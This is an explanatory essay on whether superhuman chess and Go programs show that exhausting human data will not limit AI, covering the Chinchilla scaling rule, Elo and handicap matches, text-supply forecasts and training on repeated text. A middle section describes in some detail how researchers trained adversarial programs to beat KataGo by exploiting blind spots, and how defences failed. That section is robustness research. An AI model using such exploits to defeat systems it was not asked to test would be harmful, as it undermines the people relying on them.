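# Do superhuman game-playing programs show that running out of data does not limit AI?

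## The claim and the argument behind it

A machine-learning program, called a model once it is trained, gets its abilities from examples known as training data. A training procedure works through the examples in batches, adjusting the program's internal numbers after each batch to improve its output. More data usually makes a better model. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have learned mostly from text written by people, and the supply of that text is limited. Researchers have long disagreed about whether AI will stop improving once developers have used all of it. Programs that play chess and Go better than any human often come up in that dispute, because they went well beyond the human games available to learn from.

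One version of the dispute began on 6 August 2022, when Donald Hobson posted *A Data limited future* on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for discussing how to make AI safe. Hobson (2022) described a near future in which deep learning, the dominant kind of machine learning, can do anything for which it has enough data, and little else. Language models already used most of the good text, so they would get better, "but not that much better". Self-driving cars would learn to drive by crashing around a film-set town in a desert, a thousand of them for a few months. A robot could learn to make an omelette if somebody supplied enough robots, eggs and cleaners. AI would not make breakthroughs in AI research, because there are too few examples of people making them. Humans would keep one advantage, the ability to learn from little data. Hobson thought this situation could plausibly last more than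 a decade, until someone found a much more data-efficient algorithm.

In Hobson's forecast, a machine could learn a task in one of two ways. It could learn from records, if many people did the task every day and somebody could collect them, or it could "play blindly for a million rounds" until it worked the task out. Computer games are an example of the second way.

Logan Zoellner, commenting below the post, strongly doubted the forecast and gave five reasons:

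1. Humans learn from much less data than Chinchilla, a language model introduced that March.
2. Developers had barely begun to use media other than text. YouTube alone is more than a hundred times bigger.
3. Self-play, in which a program produces its training games by playing against itself, "allows for literally limitless amounts of data".
4. Regularization methods, which discourage a model from merely memorising its examples, make data limits matter less than people claim.
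5. Models are "already weakly superhuman" in the domains where developers have used up the available data.

The fifth point is the claim at issue. Zoellner did not define "weakly superhuman", but it roughly means better than the best humans by a margin that a top human can sometimes overcome. Zoellner did not name a domain either, and Hobson brought up Go in reply.

The longest exchange in the thread was about self-play and simulation, but commenters also discussed the first point. One of them, gw, objected that evolution had "trained" humans over millions of years, so one person's lifetime of experience is only the last stage. Another, Yitz, doubted that a genome can store much of that training. Hobson answered that brains and neural networks run such different algorithms that you can't infer much about the data needs of one from those of the other. Hobson also conceded that AIXI, a theoretical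 ideal learner, would be "vastly superhuman" after training on Wikipedia alone. The limit in Hobson's forecast is therefore a limit of present neural networks, and a better algorithm could remove it. Nobody in the thread discussed the point about regularization, which researchers are still working on. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), for example, is about improved regularization.

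### Learning from people and learning from scores

Whether a shortage of human data matters depends on how a model learns. In imitation learning, a model learns to predict what people did, so every new training example has to come from a person. For example, a model learning Go is given a position from a recorded human game and assigns a probability to each legal move. Training then adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make the move the player chose more probable. Language models are first trained the same way, using human text to learn to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one.

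Reinforcement learning trains a program on scores instead of recorded answers. In Go, the program plays a game to the end, the rules determine who won, and training makes the winning choices more likely next time. The moves need not appear in any human game. The method requires a great many attempts and a way to score them. In board games, self-play supplies the attempts, because the program plays both sides and a new game takes only computing time. The rules serve as a checker, a procedure that scores an attempt without human judgement.

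In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) grant that imitation reproduces many human abilities to a competent level, but hold that on its own it "has not and likely cannot" reach superhuman intelligence across many important subjects. They are close to Hobson on this, but differ on how many tasks can give a program useful experience of its own.

### Why Chinchilla made text look scarce

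Hobson's worry about text had numbers behind it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how a developer with a fixed budget of computation should divide it between a larger model and more text. The cost of training is roughly C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, so at a given budget a model twice as large can see only half as much text. They trained more than 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters, and fitted the results with the formula

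L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never wholly predictable. The second term shrinks as the model's size, N, grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of text, D, grows. The two exponents came out close to each other, so a model twice as large needs about twice as much text.

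Developers had been following the advice of Kaplan and colleagues, who recommended in 2020 that a developer with ten times the computation make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Under the new estimate, both should increase by a factor of about 3.2. The gap widens with scale, so with a hundred times the computation, a developer should use ten times as much text rather than the three or four times recommended under the older rule.

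Hoffmann and colleagues tested the prediction by training Chinchilla on the same computing budget as an existing model called Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%. They acknowledged that this compared only one pair of models at full scale. Still, Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter became the standard rule of thumb, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also treats the best ratio as nearly constant across computing budgets.

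The rule implied that large models needed far more training data. GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, had trained on 300 billion tokens, but Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of its size should have 3.7 trillion. A model with a trillion parameters would need 21.2 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters would need about 216 trillion. Later in 2022, a blogger writing as nostalgebraist argued in a popular post that developers might be running out of data. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has since pointed out that the post relied on poorly fitted values for the formula above. The advice to grow model and data together does not depend on that fit, since two other methods in the Chinchilla study also led to it. By November 2022, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) were estimating when the shortage would arrive, in *Will we run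 out of ML data?* Commercial practice has added to the demand. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes developers who deliberately train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model is cheaper to run.

The formula also defines a data limit exactly. If D is all the text there is and the model grows without end, the second term vanishes and the loss settles at E + B/D^β. Extra computation cannot lower it further. More text can, but with β at about 0.35, halving the B/D^β term takes roughly seven times as much.

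That floor is less strict than the formula suggests, because the formula assumes that every token is new. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) identifies this assumption and replaces it with a measure of how much a reused token is worth compared with a fresh one. Developers with a fixed pool of text can train on it several times, and *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), a survey, concludes that extra passes are then a better use of computation than extra parameters, until the gains level off. More fundamentally, L measures how well a model predicts what people wrote, not how well a program plays Go, and the formula has no term for what a program learns from the scores of its own attempts. Imitation could therefore have a firm limit even if a skill that reinforcement learning can reach has none.

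### Three premises and two conclusions

Zoellner's fifth point is a single sentence, and as an answer to Hobson it leaves a step unstated. Written out, the argument would go like this:

1. In some domains, developers have already trained models on all the available data.
2. In those domains, models are better than the best humans.
3. The domains where data will run out next resemble those domains in the ways that matter.

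Therefore, running out of data will not cap what AI can do.

One might draw two conclusions here, and they need very different amounts of support. The modest one is that exhausting human data *need not* cap capability. One sound case is enough to prove this, however peculiar the domain, and the proof does not rely on premise 3. If developers trained a Go program on every human game and it went on to beat every human, then using up human records does not by itself stop a program at the human level.

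Hobson could accept all of that. In the original post, Hobson already considered any computer game within AI's reach, and in the comments expected AI to be good, and potentially superhuman, at every task with a huge amount of relevant data. The modest conclusion refutes the cruder view that a model can never surpass the people it learned from, but not Hobson's forecast.

The general conclusion is that data limits will not cap capability anywhere that matters. This does contradict Hobson, who gave advances in fundamental physics, the design of a fusion reactor and breakthroughs in AI research as examples of what AI would fail to do. The conclusion requires premise 3. Zoellner defended something like that premise in the thread by asking why those three tasks did not also count as self-play, given that computers can simulate physics, software and reactors. Hobson replied that a program tends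 to find designs that exploit a simulation's errors.

The argument needs domains to "resemble" each other only in the sense that the same learning method works in them. Premise 3 would fail if a skill learned in one domain also had to be useful in the next, since a network trained on chess is bad at Go. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) notes this but sets it aside because the learning algorithm carries over even when the trained network does not. AlphaZero, a self-play program from DeepMind, mastered both games with one method. But a method that learns from scores carries over only to domains that provide them.

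The record of past successes is a skewed sample. Silver and Sutton list tasks at which reinforcement learning had matched or exceeded people, including backgammon, Go, the video game StarCraft II and the cooling of data centres, and they say these tasks had a simulator and a clear reward signal. They write that such programs "did not leap the gap" to open-ended problems whose rewards are many and hard to define. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* makes the same objection in its subtitle: "The world isn't a giant chess game." Silver and Sutton still believe the general conclusion, or something near it. They expect measurements from the world, such as exam results, heart rates or the strength of a new material, to supply the rewards that the rules supply in Go. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to build systems that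 learn beyond the limits of human data, and Sovereign AI (2026), a British fund, announced in April 2026 that it was backing the company.

Events since 2022 partly support each side. Forethought reports that limits on the quantity and quality of data are already reducing the gains from scaling up pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict text. This fits Hobson's forecast. But Forethought also finds that newer techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace of progress in 2025, contrary to the expectation that language models would get only a little better. It adds that what models learn by reinforcement still seems to generalise poorly, so progress on the tasks they have been trained on this way may not predict progress on others.

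### Whether the fifth point repeats the third

Zoellner listed self-play and the existing superhuman models as separate reasons, but in board games they may be a single reason. Hobson connected the two in reply, writing that self-play gives limitless data, "which is why AI can absolutely be crazy good at go".

If Hobson's explanation is right, the words "available data" create a problem for premise 1. If they mean human records, premise 1 can be true of Go, and premise 2 is true because the program had another supply of data, its own games, which never ran short. Go then supports the conditional claim that a shortage of human examples does little harm where a program can produce and score its own, which Zoellner's third point had already covered. If "available data" instead means any data a model could train on, then data never ran out in Go, so premise 1 is false of Go and the argument can't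 use it as an example.

The fifth point could still support the argument on its own if models beat experts in a domain where nobody can generate new examples. This might happen in a science that works from a fixed archive of observations. It could also happen in board games, if a model that only imitated human games came to play better than the people who had played them.

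## What "weakly superhuman" means

A *weakly superhuman* program is better than the best humans on the usual measure, but a top human can still sometimes outdo it. A *strongly superhuman* program is so far ahead that the best humans almost never win on equal terms. In a game, equal terms means that both players start from the normal position and have the same time limit. The hardware can differ, so a program may examine millions of positions while its human opponent examines a few dozen.

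The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used similar words in 1993 to describe how a mind works, whereas Zoellner's claim is about how well models perform. Vinge's "weak superhumanity" is a human-like mind that runs faster than a human brain, and his "strong superhumanity" is a mind that is more than a sped-up human one. A copy of a grandmaster's mind running a thousand times faster would have only weak superhumanity in Vinge's sense, but it might be strongly superhuman at chess.

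### Which humans, how far ahead, and against whom

Whether a program counts as superhuman depends on which humans it should beat, how large its margin is, and whether its advantage holds against an opponent looking for weaknesses. A program can easily meet one of these criteria and fail another.

One example is CheXNet, a 2017 program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its developers compared it with four radiologists, and it did better than three of them, so it beat the typical radiologist in the comparison but not the best one. It was also far better than the average person, since most people can't read a chest X-ray at all. Even if it had beaten all four radiologists, there might have been a better one who did not take part or had already retired.

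Zoellner's argument depends on comparing models with the best humans. A model that beats the average radiologist may have learned from the work of better ones, in which case it has not gone beyond the human records.

CheXNet's second place out of five also doesn't show how wide the gaps between competitors were. And nobody in the comparison was trying to make the program fail, whereas an opponent in a game can study a program and aim for the positions it plays badly.

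A forum post, *At what point is Ai judged to have “superhuman performance”*, uses this last difference to define a scale of four stages. In the first, a program is weaker than the top humans, and in the second it overtakes them at normal play. In the third, people find special tactics that beat it, although it still wins normal games. In the fourth, even those tactics fail, and the post places chess at this stage. One reply explains why an average can mislead. Suppose a program beats some opponent 95% of the time and the best human beats the same opponent 90% of the time. The program looks superhuman, but if an opponent can steer the game towards the positions where it fails to win, it will lose much more than 5% of the time.

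### Elo ratings and why they don't subtract

Chess players measure margins with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the higher-rated player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as half and a loss as 0. For a rating gap of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.316, or 0.76. The weaker player would score about 24 points in 100 games. For a gap of 800 points, 10^(−2) is 0.01 and the stronger player's expected score is 0.99. The weaker player would score about one point in 100 games, perhaps from two draws. A program 200 points above the best human would therefore be weakly superhuman and one 800 points above would be strongly superhuman, though there is no sharp line between the two.

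Subtracting a top player's rating from a top program's can mislead, because the two ratings come from separate lists. Magnus Carlsen led the human list in December 2026 with 2804 points, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). The program Stockfish 17.1 had 3792 points on the May list for blitz, or fast chess, published by CCRL (2026), a volunteer group that tests chess programs against one another. With a difference of 988 points, the formula would give Carlsen about one point in 300 games.

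The subtraction isn't valid, however, because the two numbers come from separate pools of players. The formula uses only rating differences, so CCRL could add 500 points to every program on its list without changing the predictions for games between those programs. Only games between the pools can align the two scales, and top humans and top programs hardly ever play rated games against each other. The chess site Lichess says that ratings "only serve to compare the skill of players within the same rating pool". The Computer Chess Index (2026), another project that rates programs, runs some of them on Lichess to study how the scales relate, and warns that the scales are not directly comparable.

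The same program can have very different ratings in different pools. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 on one list and 3829 on another, both for chess variants with shuffled starting positions. Ratings based on human opponents vary even more. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) calculates one program's rating from a set of blitz games against masters, using four different ratings for the same opponents. The results are about 2582 on the international federation's blitz scale, 2614 on its scale for slow games, 2860 on Lichess and 3036 on Chess.com.

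### Handicap games

Handicap games avoid this problem because the program and the human play each other. In chess, the stronger side gives "odds" by starting without one of its pieces. If two masters are equally strong, the one with an extra knight should normally win.

Until recently, an extra knight was also enough for a grandmaster to beat a program. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM David Navara* (2024) lists four public matches from 2020 to 2022 in which versions of the program Komodo started without one of their knights against grandmasters, with 15 minutes per player and ten extra seconds a move. The grandmasters won all four, by 5–1, 6–3, 4–2 and 4–2.

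Leela Chess Zero is an open-source project whose program, Leela, learned chess by self-play. Contributors have since trained versions of it for playing at odds, and these do much better. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that the grandmaster Awonder Liang, starting with an extra knight, won one game, drew seven and lost six. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) reports that Nakamura, playing blitz with three minutes per player and two extra seconds a move, lost 14–2 with an extra knight and 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook. In bullet chess, which is faster still, Nakamura needed an extra queen to draw a match.

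In early 2026 the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games against a version that gives up its queen for a knight. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games, with three minutes per player plus one second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, finished ahead, with a total score of 20–14. The project notes that draws were fairly easy to get because the program generally allowed moves to be repeated when it was still far behind.

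Humans do much better with more time. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) describes games that 19 players at a Jerusalem club played against Leela in November 2025, with 90 minutes per player and 30 extra seconds a move. Leela started without a rook in 31 of them and won 18, drew eight and lost five, while moving at blitz speed and playing up to 12 games at once. But its opponents had an average rating of only 2166, far below grandmaster level. In blitz games at rook odds, it had scored 39 wins, 11 draws and nine losses against grandmasters from the world's top 50.

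From these games, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that an even match in slow chess would need a human rated about 2400 with an extra rook, or about 2600 with an extra knight. Carlsen is rated 200 points above the second figure, so if the estimate is right, he should score about 76% in slow games with an extra knight. The program's lead over the best human would then be worth less than a knight in slow chess and more than a rook in blitz. The estimate for a knight is rough, because Leela started without a knight in only two of the Jerusalem games.

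The same comparison suggests how much Vinge's faster mind would gain. The slow games gave players roughly 25 times as long as the blitz games, and Leela Chess Zero cites a usual estimate that the extra time is worth about 500 Elo points to human players. At that gap, the slower thinker would score about 5% against the faster one.

The special versions used for odds games avoid exchanging pieces and look for complicated positions in which people go wrong. Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps to run them, says they are far better at odds play than any normal program. Odds results therefore measure how well a program can exploit human mistakes from a bad position, which isn't quite the same as its lead in a normal game. Still, a program that often wins without a rook must be more than slightly better than its opponents.

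A handicap in Go gives the weaker player extra stones on the board at the start. In January 2018 FineArt, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, beat Ke Jie, then the world's leading player, after giving him two stones. The Korean program HanDol played three games against the former champion Lee Sedol in December 2019. It won the even game and split the two in which Lee had a two-stone handicap. A lead of about two stones over professionals is large, since top professionals play one another without a handicap.

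### How much room a game leaves

The game itself limits how far a program can surpass the best humans. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. So even a perfect program can't beat a player who makes no mistakes, and the best humans came close to making none. Marion Tinsley, the longtime world champion, lost only a handful of serious games in about four decades. In a 1992 match against Schaeffer's program, Chinook, he won four games, lost two and drew 33.

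If a perfect program drew every game against such a player, its expected score would be 0.5 and the Elo gap would be zero, even though nobody could ever beat the program. A narrow margin may therefore mean either that a program is only a little better than the best human or that the game leaves little room to be better. An unbeatable program is strongly superhuman only if it also beats the best humans.

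Nobody has solved chess, but most experts expect perfect play to lead to a draw there too. Draws already make up 46% of the nearly two million games behind CCRL's blitz list. The odds matches show that the best possible play is still well above human play, because Leela can start from a losing position and win when its human opponents make enough mistakes.

### The attack on KataGo

Every measure so far averages over ordinary games. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, does extremely well on them, but it is also the best-documented case of a superhuman program with a serious weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

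KataGo learned by self-play, but the adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could give KataGo's neural network any position and see the output, but it had no access to the network's internal numbers. When it looked ahead, it used that network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained program would lose nearly every game against KataGo at full strength and learn little from them, so Wang and colleagues started the adversary against early versions. Whenever it was winning often enough, they moved it on to stronger versions, and then to versions that searched further ahead.

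The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It did this by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The trick failed in all 1,000 games they tried, so they trained another adversary against the patched program.

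This one found a weakness in KataGo's play itself. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. Most human players would see the danger and save the stones, but KataGo's network misjudges whether the ring is safe. For most of the game, KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence, and that confidence often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

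Extra search helped KataGo only somewhat. Programmers count search in visits, roughly the number of positions a program examines before a move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human at 4,096 visits, yet the adversary won 97% of games at that setting. With ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. The adversary's training had used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

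The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who lose to professionals, who lose to KataGo. Elo ratings cannot describe this cycle because they assume that a single number captures each player's strength. A reply to *At what point is Ai judged to have “superhuman performance”* suggests a better measure for such cases: the strongest player whom a program beats more than 40% of the time, and the weakest player who beats it more than 60% of the time. For KataGo, the best professionals fit the first description and the adversary fits the second.

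People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start. A professional with that head start would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since beaten several other leading Go programs in the same way.

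### Three attempts to repair it

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games, 0.08% at first, from positions that occur in the attack. KataGo learned to beat the original adversary. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved program, it soon won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo, along with two others. For one of these, they alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training an adversary against the latest KataGo, for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, a design that builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the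 board directly. KataGo's main developer had suggested that the local design might explain the weakness. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

| Defence | KataGo's visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on attack positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on attack positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on attack positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
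| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows come from different adversaries, so they don't show how one attack fares as search increases. The adversary that won 81% of games after the nine rounds won only 4% when KataGo had 4,096 visits, and a different adversary, the last one from the rounds themselves, won 42% at the highest setting. The defences made attacks harder, but they took more computation to build than the attacks on them. The 81% adversary needed less than 5% of the computation used to build the program it beat.

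Nearly all the successful attacks still used a ring. The exception was the adversary with the 91% win rate, which got KataGo to give away two stones and then used a rule against repeating positions to stop it from recapturing. A human sees only slight differences between the rings, and a novice can learn the defence from a short explanation. KataGo learned to handle the rings it had practised on but misjudged a new variation.

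Tseng and colleagues conclude that the convolutional design doesn't cause the weakness, since the transformer had it too, and they suspect that self-play does. A program that plays only itself faces an opponent with the same strength and the same misjudgements. If neither side can attack a ring effectively, the games contain few examples of a ring being captured, and playing millions more may not help. Zoellner calls self-play data "literally limitless", but an unlimited number of games may still leave out positions that a program needs to learn from. Training against a varied population of opponents might fill the gap, and Tseng and colleagues recommend trying it.

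### Chess, Go and backgammon

For chess, Zoellner's "weakly" understates the best programs' strength. The odds matches leave little doubt that they are strongly superhuman on average, and nobody has published a way for humans to beat them regularly from the normal starting position. Tactics aimed at computers mostly produce draws. In a reply to Kaufman, one amateur who was given an extra rook described drawing five and losing nine of 14 blitz games against Leela. In several of the games, the amateur blocked the position and moved the king back and forth.

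Go programs are also strongly superhuman on average, but the versions of KataGo that researchers have attacked are not even weakly superhuman in the worst case, because a person who knows the attack can expect to win. David Wu, who first developed KataGo, said in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024) that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Adam Gleave, who worked on both studies, now prefers the term "typically superhuman".

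"Weakly superhuman" fits backgammon best, partly because of the dice. TD-Gammon, a self-play program from the early 1990s, came close to the best humans, and its successors play better, but a strong human with good rolls can still beat any of them. A program that wins 55% of single games against the world champion is only 35 Elo points ahead, and the champion would still win or tie almost one in five matches of 100 games. Luck would also narrow a perfect player's margin, so a narrow margin in backgammon is weak evidence that a program has much room to improve. The dice also make a program's weaknesses harder to exploit, since an opponent who knows of a position it plays badly can't be sure of reaching it.

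## What it means for data to be exhausted

Zoellner's claim is about domains in which developers have exhausted the available data, and "exhausted" can mean two things. Data is *used up* when every available example has gone into training. It is *saturated* when more examples of the same kind would barely improve the model.

A developer can run out of data before more data stops helping, and the reverse can also happen. A hospital might have only 500 scans of a rare disease. A developer could train a model on all of them, and it would still get much better with 5,000. By contrast, a model that recognises cats will stop improving long before anyone runs out of cat pictures.

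Whether data is used up depends on what counts as available, which changes with the law, prices and what developers know how to use. Saturation, the point at which more data stops improving a model, usually comes sooner for a small model than for a large one. It also depends on the skill, since the same examples may be plenty for one skill and far too few for another.

Data can also fall short in ways that more of the same would not fix. Forethought distinguishes three kinds of shortage:

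- **Quantity.** The developer needs more data like the data already in hand, such as more Wikipedia articles.
- **Quality.** The data shows the right skill, but not done well enough. Experts' step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems would help, and so would throwing out bad examples.
- **Coverage.** The data doesn't show the skill at all. A developer might have thousands of finished financial models in Excel, for example, but no record of how anybody built them.

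"Used up" and "saturated" both describe the quantity of data. A developer whose data is saturated has enough of it, but the data may still be of poor quality or fail to cover some situations. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones looks like a coverage problem.

### A billion chess games

Human chess games are among the most plentiful records of human activity. *Transcendence* (2024), a study of chess models, used about a billion games that people played on Lichess between January and October 2023. Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would finish fewer than 200,000. At the 2023 rate, Lichess players alone add about 100 million games a month, so human chess games are not about to run out.

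Records of human games do seem close to saturated for one task, predicting the move a person will play. Maia-2, a model built for this task, trained on 169 million games. *Otter* (2026) presents a model with about 31% less training data and 34% fewer parameters that still predicted slightly more moves correctly, 55.2% against 53.3%, by using the earlier moves of the game and the players' time. The comparison is loose because the two models trained on different mixes of games. Data may also have mattered, since a version of Otter that saw only the current position, as Maia-2 does, predicted only 47.6% of moves correctly.

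Making the model larger doesn't help much either. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of a newer model on Lichess blitz games. Increasing its size about sixteenfold, from 5 million to 79 million parameters, raised the share of moves it predicted correctly by 1.7 percentage points, from 55.4% to 57.1%. The middle size, with 23 million parameters, predicted 56.6%. According to *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), accuracy can't get near 100% for amateurs because the same player won't always choose the same move in the same position.

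This evidence for saturation is indirect. A direct test would be to train the same design once on 100 million games and once on a billion, then compare the two.

The shortage of high-quality games is much clearer. Monroe and colleagues describe ratings that run from about 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest humans, with most games in the middle of the range, so they had to sample unevenly to give every level the same weight. Another billion games would contain the same mix of players. A few games will show superhuman play because somebody cheated with a program, and an ordinary player sometimes finds the move the best program would choose. But the collection has few or no honest games in which a player stays above the human level from start to finish.

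Chess is a poor example of a domain where developers ran short of useful human data. They have more human games than a model needs to learn to predict human moves, but those games don't show play better than a human's. Developers may, however, run out of text while more of it would still help.

### How much text is left

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. In a 2024 revision called *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues moved the most likely date to 2028.

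One estimate of the amount of text on the indexed web starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. An average page has roughly 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, so the index holds between 400 and 500 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure gives a median estimate of 510 trillion, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

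Villalobos and colleagues then adjusted the stock for quality and repetition. They assumed that only 10% to 40% of web text was worth keeping, because developers can discard most of it without harming the model. They also multiplied the stock by three to five, because developers can train on the same text several times. Epoch AI's article of the same name gives the result as about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. That figure counts repeats, so the number of different tokens is smaller, perhaps 60 to 100 trillion.

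The largest training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. Llama 3, a 2024 model from Meta, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At that growth rate, a training set of this size would reach 300 trillion tokens in about three and a half years. The full forecast also allows for limits on computing power, and gives an 80% chance that developers will use up the stock between 2026 and 2032. They would use it up sooner if they trained small models on extra text. The forecast date is 2027 if they use five times the usual number of tokens per parameter, and 2025 if they use 100 times. Meta used about ten times the usual ratio for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

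The forecast moved by four years because researchers learned more about how to use existing text, not because anyone found more of it. They learned that carefully filtered web pages can train a model better than collections of books and papers, which raised the estimated stock of good text about fivefold. They also learned that repeating text during training does little harm at first, which multiplied the effective stock by a further two to five.

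Other sources of human text would not change the date much. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media and private messages could bring the total to about three quadrillion tokens, but that this would delay the shortage by only a year and a half, even if there were no legal or privacy obstacles to using them. They also considered paying people to write. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

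The 2028 estimate is still in use. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* repeats the range of 2026 to 2032, but adds that some leading researchers say the good text has already run out. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because several of the largest developers no longer publish the size of their training sets. New web pages are also a worse source of human writing than they used to be. The report cites an analysis by the company Graphite, which found that AI had generated more than half of newly published online content since January 2025.

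*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the amount of web text grows by 3% a year while the computation used for pre-training grows fourfold. Under the Chinchilla rule, four times the computation requires twice as much text. After five years at these rates, a developer who followed the rule would need 32 times as much text, while the amount of web text would have grown by only 16%.

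### Training on the same text again

A developer with no new text can train on the old text again. Researchers call each pass an epoch. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues studied how much repeated passes help. *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found up to four epochs nearly as good as the same amount of new text, and that the benefit of further passes then shrank quickly.

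After enough passes over the same data, the model gets worse. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens, about a fortieth of what the Chinchilla rule recommends. Its loss on text it had not trained on was lowest after 16 epochs, or passes, and then rose until they stopped at 100. The model was overfitting, which means it was memorising its training text instead of learning patterns that also hold in other text.

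Kim and colleagues asked how well a developer could do with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computation. They used 200 million tokens of web text, roughly the length of 1,600 long novels. For a baseline, they kept ordinary settings but used the best number of epochs and the best model size they could find. Increasing either one eventually made the results worse. For example, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The baseline's best loss was 3.75.

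Their first improvement was stronger weight decay, a form of regularization that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter stays large only if the training examples keep pushing it away from zero, so the model retains patterns that recur throughout the text more easily than the details of one passage. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1. With so little text, the best value was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters and 3.2 for the two largest models, more than 30 times the usual setting.

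Larger models were now better again. For a model with N billion parameters, the loss closely followed

loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

At 1.4 billion parameters, the formula gives about 3.47. Even an infinitely large model would not get below 3.43.

Their second improvement was to train several models and combine them in an ensemble. Each model trained on the same text, but started from different random parameters and processed the text in a different order. They averaged the models' outputs to predict the next token. Together, three models with 300 million parameters each achieved a lower loss than the 3.43 they estimated for a single model of unlimited size. A theory by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li may explain why. Several clues may indicate the right answer, and a single model tends to learn only some of them. Models with different starting points learn different clues, so the average draws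 on more of them.

A model in an ensemble also worked best with twice as many epochs and half as much weight decay as it would need on its own. It then overfits somewhat more, but the other models don't share all of its errors.

Kim and colleagues measured the gains as data efficiency: how many times more text the baseline would need to reach the same loss.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Lowest loss | Data efficiency, estimated limit | Data efficiency, best system trained |
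|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 (estimated limit) | 2.29 | 2.09 |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 (estimated limit) | 5.17 | 3.75 |

The headline figure of 5.17 means that the baseline would need just over a billion tokens to do as well. Kim and colleagues reached it by extrapolating twice. They first estimated how well an ensemble of infinitely many models of a given size would perform, then used those estimates to extrapolate to models that were infinitely large too. The best ensemble they actually trained had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each and a data efficiency of 3.75.

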